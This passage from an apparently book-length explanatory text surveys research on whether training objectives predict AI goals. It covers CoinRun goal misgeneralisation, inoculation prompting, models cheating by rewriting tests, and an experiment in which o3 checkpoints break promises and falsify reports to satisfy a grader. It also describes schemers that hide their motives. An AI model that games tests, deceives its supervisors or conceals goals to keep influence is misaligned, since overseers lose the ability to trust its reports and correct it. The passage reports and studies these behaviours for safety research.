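Weighting therefore raises the reported probabilities, as the doctors would want, but it can also reduce the benefit of further learning. Suppose there are two equally large groups of X-rays, and 50 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of the other show pneumonia. The average rate is 70 per cent, and a network that can't tell the groups apart reports 99.6 per cent for every image. If it learned the difference, it would report 99.0 per cent for one group and 99.9 per cent for the other. These reports are so close together that learning the difference lowers the weighted loss by only 7 per cent, whereas it would lower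 the ordinary loss by 17 per cent.

But the same calculation gives the opposite result when pneumonia is rare. If the two groups have rates of 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, learning to tell them apart lowers the weighted loss by 8 per cent and the ordinary loss by only 4 per cent. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Only 0.3 per cent of their training X-rays showed pneumonia, so the simple two-class version of the theory does not explain their pneumonia result. The real task had more classes, which they expect to worsen the distortion. The theory is more convincing for the photographs, where the classes were equally common and the improvements were largest.

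Autor and colleagues describe their model as an "as if" account, since the network need not work out a probability and then decide what to report. Gradient descent only follows the slope of the loss, and "a weaker incentive to learn" means the slope is flatter in the directions that would separate the two groups. The goal-based description is still useful because it explains why an engineer may get a worse model by writing the designer's priorities directly into the loss. However, Autor and colleagues developed this explanation to account for their results, whereas McCoy and colleagues used the objective to predict theirs.

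### The coin at the end of the level

A training objective predicts a model's behaviour much less reliably when two things that always occurred together in training later occur separately. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first circulated the experiment in 2021 and reported it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They gave the agent, the program that controls the character, a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

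They then moved the coin to random places. The agent dodged the obstacles as skilfully as before but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains capable in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The reward rule was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward on every training level, as "reach doors" and "reach red things" did in the imaginary maze of Hubinger and colleagues.

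The coin had some influence on the agent's behaviour, but much less than the place where the coin had been during training. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often the agent would have run into an invisible coin by accident, and it picked up the real coin somewhat more often than that.

It was unclear whether the agent was instead heading for the wall at the end or simply going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. But another part of the agent, used in training to estimate how much reward would follow from each situation, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. No single goal fitted both the agent's movements, which matched "go right", and its estimates, which matched "reach the wall".

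In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so this preference must have come from the network, the training algorithm or the way the images represented the objects. Someone who knew only the reward rule could have predicted that the agent would find yellow lines, but not what it would do when there were none.

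Langosco and colleagues also wanted to distinguish agents with a wrong goal from agents with no goal. They compared how well two kinds of description predicted an agent's path through a small grid. One kind assumed that the agent was heading for a particular square, and the other that it was following a fixed rule for moving, with no destination. When an agent went to the place where its target used to be, the comparison gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck after they moved its starting point, the probability was 7 per cent. A goal claim tested this way can turn out to be false, so it avoids the triviality problem. However, the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

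### When a proxy survives training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) investigates how many such levels training needs.

Suppose a simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, scoring 1 for finding it and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner scores at least 0.99 on average. The best possible average is 1, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the best could produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training can produce a model that pursues a proxy goal on every level. This can happen when the share of levels where the proxy and the true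 goal differ is no larger than the gap training leaves between the model's average score and the best possible one. They prove only that this is possible, because the outcome also depends on which solutions the network and the training algorithm make more likely.

One remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's score. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 on any maze where it misses the cheese, however rare such mazes are. If training reduced the largest regret on any maze to 0.01, it would rule this mouse out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training keeps an agent's regret below a given amount on every available level, its average score on any mix of those levels will be within that amount of the best possible.

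Existing programs only approximate this method, by searching for levels where the agent's regret seems high and training on those levels more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested them on three simple maze games. In two of the games, ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the third game, 1 per cent was enough. The regret-based programs generally needed fewer such levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, for example, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels had it elsewhere.

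The exception was a game in which the mouse collects keys to open chests. One regret-based program did worse than ordinary training there, because it had to estimate the best possible score from the scores the agent had already achieved. Chests were scarce on the levels that mattered, so the agent seldom did well on them and the program's estimate was too low. When the researchers supplied the true best score, the same program did well even when those levels were very rare.

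### The same answers with a different instruction

Training examples can also be ambiguous about when a model should behave in a certain way. Suppose engineers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further, on requests for short programs that each pass a given test. Each example answer cheats by returning the one value that the test checks. The model might learn to cheat whenever it writes programs, or only when someone wants it to.

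Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used this ambiguity to keep a model from learning to cheat in *Inoculation Prompting*. They kept the cheating answers in the training data but added an instruction to each request, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When they later gave the model requests without that instruction, it cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than a model trained on the same answers with ordinary requests. With two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning, although every training answer was a cheat.

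Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to use the programming language C#, worked much worse than relevant ones. Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on three other unwanted habits, including sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with users who had made an arithmetic mistake. In that experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Few people would predict that difference from the training objective or the meaning of the words.

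One possible explanation is that the instruction to cheat leaves the model with less to learn. In this kind of training, each example raises the model's score for the given answer in proportion to 1 minus the probability it already has. If a cheating answer has a probability of 1 per cent after an ordinary request, this factor is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 90 per cent, the factor is only 0.1, so training changes the model's general tendency to cheat much less.

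This explanation implies that an instruction should work better if it makes the untrained model misbehave more. Wichers and colleagues could test this in four cases and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth case, with a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, but they still reduced cheating afterwards. This explanation can't account for that result. The model may have learned to cheat only when the instruction is present.

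### A few bad examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly earlier training can affect which solution a later objective produces. In its task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for instance 2 × 3 × 4 to make 24. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both files and receives the reward whenever the test passes, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the problem, or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

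When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with this reward, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the arithmetic, although cheating would have earned them the same reward. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on 15,599 example solutions written by another model, about 1.2 per cent of which were cheats. These models hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. By the end, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96.3 per cent of problems when it gave its most probable answers and on 85 per cent when it chose its words at random according to their probabilities.

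When they removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the same model almost never cheated and solved about 78 per cent of the problems honestly. Another model, Llama3.1-8B, did not learn to cheat even with the bad examples left in. The reward rule was the same in all these runs, so it can't explain why some models cheated and others did not. (Nor does cheating show that a model wants the reward, which is a separate question.)

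Inoculation also reduced cheating. Khalifa and colleagues told the Qwen model to exploit the loophole during reinforcement learning, then left that instruction out when they tested it. Cheating fell below 20 per cent, but early in training the model also solved fewer problems without cheating, and that number only partly recovered. Removing the bad examples beforehand, or reducing the reward when the model tampered with the files, did less harm to its real performance.

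### Limits of inoculation

Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as trying to avoid oversight. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether inoculation, an instruction that presents cheating as acceptable, prevents it. They trained a large language model by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat ended up doing so on nearly every problem. Those trained with an ordinary instruction also became more misaligned on other tests, while those trained with inoculation scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Two models could therefore cheat equally often in training and still behave very differently elsewhere.

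Jose and Stastny then tried to deliver the same message before reinforcement learning instead of during it. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view and defended it when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without either the documents or an inoculating instruction. The model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat would change it.

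They suggest this is because the documents had to override a link the model had already learned between cheating and bad behaviour. Documents that created a new link, between cheating and particular ethical opinions, did have the intended effect. Inoculation by instruction may not be fully reliable either, since Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

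Even when inoculation works, the model may still have learned the unwanted behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) trained three newer models on programming examples with cheating answers. Without inoculation, one of them, a Qwen model, cheated on 96.3 per cent of new problems. A version of inoculation that also mixed in honest examples reduced this to 4.9 per cent, but much of the cheating could return when the inoculation instruction was used again. Africa and Holmes conclude that inoculation hides a behaviour rather than deleting it. Their own method makes the hidden behaviour harder to bring back, but it failed for sycophancy and harassment.

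### When the objective is a good guide

These experiments suggest that an objective predicts a model's behaviour best on inputs like those in training, and when training has ruled out other solutions that would have scored about as well. If two solutions behave alike on every training input, the objective does not favour the intended one, and the difference will appear only on new kinds of input. A high training score is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do elsewhere, unless the training inputs included cases where the likely alternatives would have scored badly.

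In the cipher tests, McCoy and colleagues predicted that the models would do worse on scrambled sentences, which are rare on the Internet. For that they only had to know which inputs were unusual, and they could also guess the kind of mistake, such as "own" for "owl". By contrast, to predict that the CoinRun agent would run past the coin, someone would have had to know which of several equally successful habits it had learned.

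Ruling out alternatives is difficult when nobody knows what they are. Wichers and colleagues point out that engineers have to know about an unwanted behaviour in advance to write an instruction requesting it. Engineers can train on the levels with the highest regret without naming the proxy, but they need levels on which the proxy fails and a reward rule that is still correct on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume such a rule, and note that in practice reward rules may be wrong in exactly these rare cases.

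## Tests of whether a trained model pursues reward or any other goal

A language model that cheats by rewriting a test may have learned a habit of editing test files, or it may have made the edit because it expected a good score. These two causes look alike in training but lead to different behaviour once the scoring changes.

In the earlier example with answers A and B, the reward only determined how the program changed θ. Many people nevertheless compare reinforcement learning to dog training, where a dog learns that sitting brings biscuits and then sits to get them, and they expect a well-trained model to work for its reward in the same way. Critics object that the model never gets anything like a biscuit. One critic compares training to breeding instead. Someone who asks a hundred dogs to sit, and breeds only from those that do, will eventually have dogs that sit on command, without any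 dog getting a biscuit. The breeding comparison is also imperfect, because the update adjusts one network rather than choosing among many. But unlike the comparison with dog training, it leaves open what the resulting dogs want.

### Turner's argument

The best-known case against the biscuit picture comes from Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing its task without reward. The essay argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such agents. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The argument then runs as follows:

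1. Each press changes the network so that the robot's recent actions become more likely in similar situations.
2. While the robot was tidying, its network was mostly processing information about the rubbish, the bin and its own arm. The press therefore strengthens computations about those things.
3. A press could also strengthen a computation about reward, but most easily if such a computation was already helping to produce the robot's actions.
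4. A cleverer robot might work out that the button changes its network, and consider pressing the button itself. But its decisions still come from computations about rubbish, which give it no reason to press.
5. It even has a reason not to. Pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as the imaginary maze with red doors illustrated, so the same reasoning would imply that agents must want those things too.

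Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behaviour with the highest possible reward, but they assume that the algorithm takes account of every action in every situation. Turner points out that if human learning met that condition, it would drive people across the world to take any drug that was rewarding enough, even if they had never tried it. A real agent can't try everything, because some actions would destroy it.

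In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay's scope to policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Some other programs are literally designed to aim at reward, such as one that predicts how much reward each plan would bring and carries out the plan with the highest prediction.

### Objections

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the essay that a system that understands the world well will usually score higher by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore come to favour systems that choose by expected reward. Lukas Finnveden added that this is especially likely when people do the scoring. Their ratings nearly always differ slightly from any other target, so a model can nearly always gain a little by predicting what the rater will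 like.

Steve Byrnes replied that a slight advantage in reward doesn't always decide the outcome. Training methods often include terms that favour some solutions over others, and these could outweigh that advantage. An agent that first came to value completing the task might also avoid situations that would change its values.

Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Hubinger, said that the paper had already made the basic point of Turner's essay. Turner disliked that the paper calls reward an "objective", but both agreed that a reward function can shape a model without becoming the model's goal. The remaining dispute is over two empirical questions, how often training rewards something other than the intended task and whether the model can detect when this happens.

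### A withdrawn argument and a prediction

Turner has since withdrawn the argument that a system has no information about reward early in reinforcement learning, and so will have formed other goals by the time it learns about reward. This may be true of a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

Extending the earlier one-parameter example shows why this matters. Let the odds of picking up rubbish depend on at + br as they did on θ. Here t is 1 if the network detects rubbish, r is 1 if it predicts a reward, and the weights a and b both start at 0. If the network does not represent reward, r is always 0, and one rewarded pickup raises a to 0.5 and leaves b at 0. If it predicts a reward whenever it detects rubbish, the same pickup raises both weights to 0.5. The action then has a 62 per cent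 chance when only one of t and r is 1, whichever it is. More training in which t and r always match would keep the two weights equal.

For this and other reasons, Turner now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have learned from stories that clever AIs chase reward, and may then imitate them. Engineers could probably also produce a reward optimiser on purpose.

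Turner still expects that ordinary training will not produce a model that pursues reward. People use "reward hacking" both for finding an unintended way to do a task, such as hard-coding the answers to its tests, and for pursuing the reward number for its own sake. Turner thinks nearly all the known cases are the first kind. In an experiment at Anthropic, Denison and colleagues tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is some evidence for Turner's view, though a model can pursue reward without tampering with it. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because a model that writes "to get a higher reward" may mean only "to do this well".

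Turner has also made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. It says that nobody will publish a credible demonstration of a system that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, in over 70 per cent of cases and across varied tasks.
- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions or examples that taught it to maximise reward.
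- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing a stored value or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second prediction adds a further condition, that the behaviour must not come merely from imitating what the model has read about AI.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment on reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues reasoned that if a model acts in a certain way because it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards this, then changing the belief should change the action.

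Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents, as Jose and Stastny did. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simplest, but capable models often suspect a test. In one trial, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. In the main experiments, each copy of a model trained on about 9,200 documents, including news articles, memos and textbook passages. The documents described what different parties preferred but never how an AI behaved, so the model could not simply imitate an example.

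Telling the model only about the grader would not be enough to show which goal it pursues. If it learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts to use them, it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Something similar happened in an early trial, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and began to write them.

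Højmark and colleagues dealt with this by setting the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred written-out loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and about zero if it gives both equal weight. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. They used two other matters of style as well, the choice of quotation marks and error handling.

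To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published parameters, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes a single version's gap harder to interpret than the difference between two versions' gaps.

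A second check used models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. For comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, which learned to cheat less strongly, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

The researchers then studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at successive stages of training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over every other party grew during the run. Gaps between two parties other than the grader changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four task sets the researchers studied most closely and mixed on the other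 two.

### Promises kept and broken

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the model would be dishonest to finish a task. The model needed a restricted editing tool to complete a programming job, but its supervisor would grant access only if it promised never to use the tool. The model could therefore finish the job only by breaking its promise. The percentages show how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

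| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that did what its developers wanted would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column. Both checkpoints broke it less often there, and the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

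Before training on any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate in the table, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. Training it on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing barely changed this rate, while training it on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty lowered the rate to 9 per cent. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

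In one case, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It also wrote that the grader ran unit tests and that an honest answer would fail them. It then made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, so it shows only that such reasoning occurs.

These results are good evidence that the late checkpoint acted on beliefs about its grader, and some evidence that reinforcement learning increased this behaviour. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 78 points. When the researchers repeated one style experiment five times on a smaller model, the final results differed by no more than 4 points. They also concluded that the growing gap on coding style was not due to later checkpoints remembering the documents better.

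But all the evidence about change during training comes from a single run, and most of it from short tasks. Training on the documents may also have altered the models in ways nobody checked. The percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which also went through safety training.

### Reward as an end or as a means

A model might value its grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval to avoid modification and pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since either kind of model would change its behaviour if it learned that the grader rewarded something different, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

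Turner's prediction requires more than this kind of sensitivity. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded finishing, breaking the promise brought both the reward and a completed task, so the choice doesn't show which mattered. The opposite condition is more informative because the model had to give up the task to get the reward. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise and gave up the task 91 per cent of the time. Ordinary honesty alone probably doesn't explain this, because the same checkpoint usually broke the promise before it was trained on the documents.

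Even so, Turner's prediction concerns varied tasks, not just two tests of honesty, and keeping a promise does not involve tampering with a grader. In a wider set of tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of cases, well below 70 per cent.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, contains a case much closer to Turner's definition. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt showed that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4, giving up the task for the reward, though one answer can't show a reliable preference.

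Anthropic has looked for signs of such behaviour inside its models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when the model had written nothing about grading. Such awareness does not establish that the model pursues a high grade. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which comes closer to showing that the representation affects the model's choices.

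### Several motives that fit the same training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's "behavioural selection model" describes which motives training strengthens when several would earn the same reward. The motives in this model are as-if goals. Each is a pattern in the network that makes actions more likely when the network predicts they will lead to a certain result, and it gains influence if those actions cause training to strengthen it.

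Suppose that a coding model earns one point for each of ten tests its program passes, and that one of the tests is wrong.

- A model that wants to write correct code earns 9 points, because a correct program fails the faulty test.
- A model that wants reward writes whatever passes and earns 10.
- A model that wants something far in the future, such as a world full of paperclips, also earns 10 if it works out that a high score will keep it in use and give it influence. Researchers call such a model a schemer.
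- A model with a patchwork of narrower aims, such as writing correct code and making every failed test pass, earns 10 as well.

Only the model with the motive that the engineers intended scores below the maximum. If they corrected the faulty test, all four models would earn 10 points and the reward would no longer favour any of them.

The models could behave very differently after training. If the developers credibly offer a high reward for a harmful act, a model that pursues reward should accept, even if it expects them to retrain it afterwards. A schemer has reason to refuse, because accepting would reveal its motives and it could then lose the influence it needs. A model with a patchwork of aims might do either, depending on which aims the situation triggers.

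Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who take reward-seeking seriously should also consider similar motives. A typical reward-seeker pursues a high reward in the current episode, the single task it is working on. Another model might pursue whatever makes its present tendencies more influential after training. The two would usually act alike, but the second would refuse a reward that led the developers to remove those tendencies.

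Reward doesn't determine which of these motives a model learns, so other influences must. Many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, which makes training more likely to produce one of them. But pursuing reward directly takes less reasoning, and following narrow habits takes even less. The text used to train a model before reinforcement learning also makes some motives easier to learn. These influences favour different motives, and the behavioural selection model provides no way to weigh them. Training also doesn't always produce the highest-scoring motive, because it can't strengthen an action the model never tries.

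The behavioural selection model is therefore more useful for designing tests than for forecasting. For example, it shows why the experiment on promises couldn't distinguish schemers from models that value approval for its own sake. Both would follow the grader's supposed preferences as long as the grader had power over them.

### Scoring a mouse in a maze

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes a more general approach, measuring how strongly a system pursues any goal that an observer can specify. It turns Dennett's intentional stance into a formula: a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming the goal improves predictions of its choices.

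In their simplest example, cheese is to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. An observer can assume that the mouse wants cheese without assuming that it always succeeds. For each possible success rate, the observer predicts the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which here means going towards the cheese with some probability q.

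The best prediction uses q = 0.8. The observer scores it by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and subtracts the score of a coin toss:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the position of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the score a minus sign in such cases.

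MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the outcome values by the same number doesn't change the score, and that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. However, scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable, because the maximum rises with the number of choices. With two choices between two options, the maximum is 1.39.

The measure can distinguish between two goals only if the observations include situations where those goals would lead to different behaviour. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for wanting cheese and 0.69 for wanting to be on the left. If the cheese had been on the left in every trial, the mouse would have scored 0.69 for both. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's behaviour in its training levels could not show whether its goal was to reach the coin or to go right.

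When an observer doesn't know what the goal might be, MacDermott and colleagues suggest searching a range of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The observer has to limit the range in advance, or the triviality problem returns.

The score also depends on what the observer records. Suppose a mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but its sense of smell is right only 60 per cent of the time. An observer who records only where the cheese is would give the mouse a score of 0.02. An observer who also records the direction the smell seemed to come from would give it 0.69, because the mouse always follows the smell. The first observer mistakes a poor sense of smell for a lack of interest, although the mouse is doing its best to reach the cheese.

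### Comparing a model's moves with its own map

To avoid this mistake with a language model, researchers need to find out how the model represents its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to do this with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model in the experiments on graders. They gave it mazes drawn in text, between 7 and 15 squares wide, and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

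The model chose good moves less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on a habit such as always heading for one corner.

Keys did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. The instruction to reach the goal therefore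 explained most, but not all, of the model's behaviour.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right for about 70 per cent of squares. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it located walls poorly.

With this rough map, the model's moves could be judged against the maze as the model seemed to represent it. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, an average of 58 per cent would have been correct on the decoded map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible steps towards a goal that the model represented in slightly the wrong place. Some of the matches will be accidental, because in an open maze two of the four directions usually shorten the route. Overall, the model's moves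 fitted the real maze better than the decoded map, so the probe must have missed some of the model's information about the maze.

The probe also read the map less accurately after the model had reasoned about its move, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 per cent. Another probe's accuracy at predicting the next step rose from 42 to 66 per cent. The researchers think the model's activity shifts from representing the maze to choosing an action.

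None of this proves that the model uses the map to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity in a single layer, at the places in the text where they had read the map, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, at certain other places. A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, at least not in the form the probe finds it.

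### Can such a measure be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. One of their arguments raises an old philosophical difficulty, which is that the same behaviour fits goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Each description predicts the same run, and one can always add more detail.

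They also object that pursuing a goal can look the same as not pursuing it. In a maze without cheese, a hungry mouse and an indifferent one may both wander about, and the formula of MacDermott and colleagues gives every possible behaviour there a score of 0. Looking inside the system may not help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to identify a network's task from its parameters did no better than chance.

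They conclude that a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. This seems right, since the mouse with the poor sense of smell scored 0.02 or 0.69 depending on what the observer recorded. But that doesn't make the score a matter of opinion, because any two observers who record the same things about the mouse will calculate the same score, just as any two who measure speed against the same reference point will get the same speed.

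Experiments can also separate many of the descriptions that fit a single run. For example, offering the mouse bread can test whether it is after cheese or any food. Such tests never rule out every alternative, but engineers rarely need them to. The experiment on promises only had to distinguish following the grader from following OpenAI's leadership. The classifier's failure shows that raw parameters are hard to read, but a goal may still leave a trace in a network's activity while it runs. Arghal and colleagues found the approximate position of the goal square in that activity, though the prompt had told the model where the square was, and a model can know where a goal is without pursuing it.

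Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. The measures are harder to apply when two mice compete for one piece of cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing. The other mouse's best move depends on which is true, and on what the first mouse expects it to do. The calculation that worked for one mouse assumes that nothing else in the maze responds to the mouse in this way, and methods that drop this assumption quickly become too slow as the number of possible choices grows. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents interact in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They admit that this approach also has a problem, because a useful simulation has to anticipate how people will use the agents.

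## Arguments from natural selection to neural-network training

Long before researchers could test trained models for goals, people predicted what such models would want by comparing training with human evolution. The best-known version appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. They set out the comparison in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement. In outline, it runs:

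1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for a single objective, passing on their genes.
2. The people who resulted want other things, such as tasty food, friendship and love.
3. Gradient descent shapes AI models in a similar way, by strengthening whatever internal features improve performance.
4. So training a model for some aim need not produce a model that wants it.

They first explain the second premise using squirrels, whose ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them could have understood that stored food would let them breed in spring. An inherited urge to bury nuts worked without that understanding. Similarly, our ancestors' genes could link a sweet taste to pleasure much more easily than build in a concept of nutrition. Soares adds on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that the gap between tasty and healthy food was small until people invented fast food and Oreos.

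Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude that a very capable AI will probably pursue something that seems pointless to people. The four steps above are not enough to support this stronger conclusion.

### The argument without a goal for selection

The first premise treats selection as having a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares often put words that imply a goal in quotation marks, as when they write that natural selection "wanted" a certain kind of squirrel, but they use no such marks when they refer to "nature's singular drive". In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they imagine selection as an engineer who hopes for a species that reliably pursues one outcome and who would see the variety of human values as a bad sign. An older essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, jokingly personifies evolution as an Evolution Fairy obsessed with genetic fitness.

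The word "objective" makes what the second premise describes look like a failure. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist says that farmers could be described as breeding cows for fitness, since the cows they select are the ones that leave calves, but people say farmers breed cows for milk. By that standard, selection shaped humans to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, and people do want most of those things. *Evolution Solved Alignment* calls human intelligence a triumph by evolution's measure. Each verdict depends on which as-if goal the writer assigns to selection.

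The argument can do without any such goal:

1. Among our ancestors, inherited traits that led to more surviving descendants became more common.
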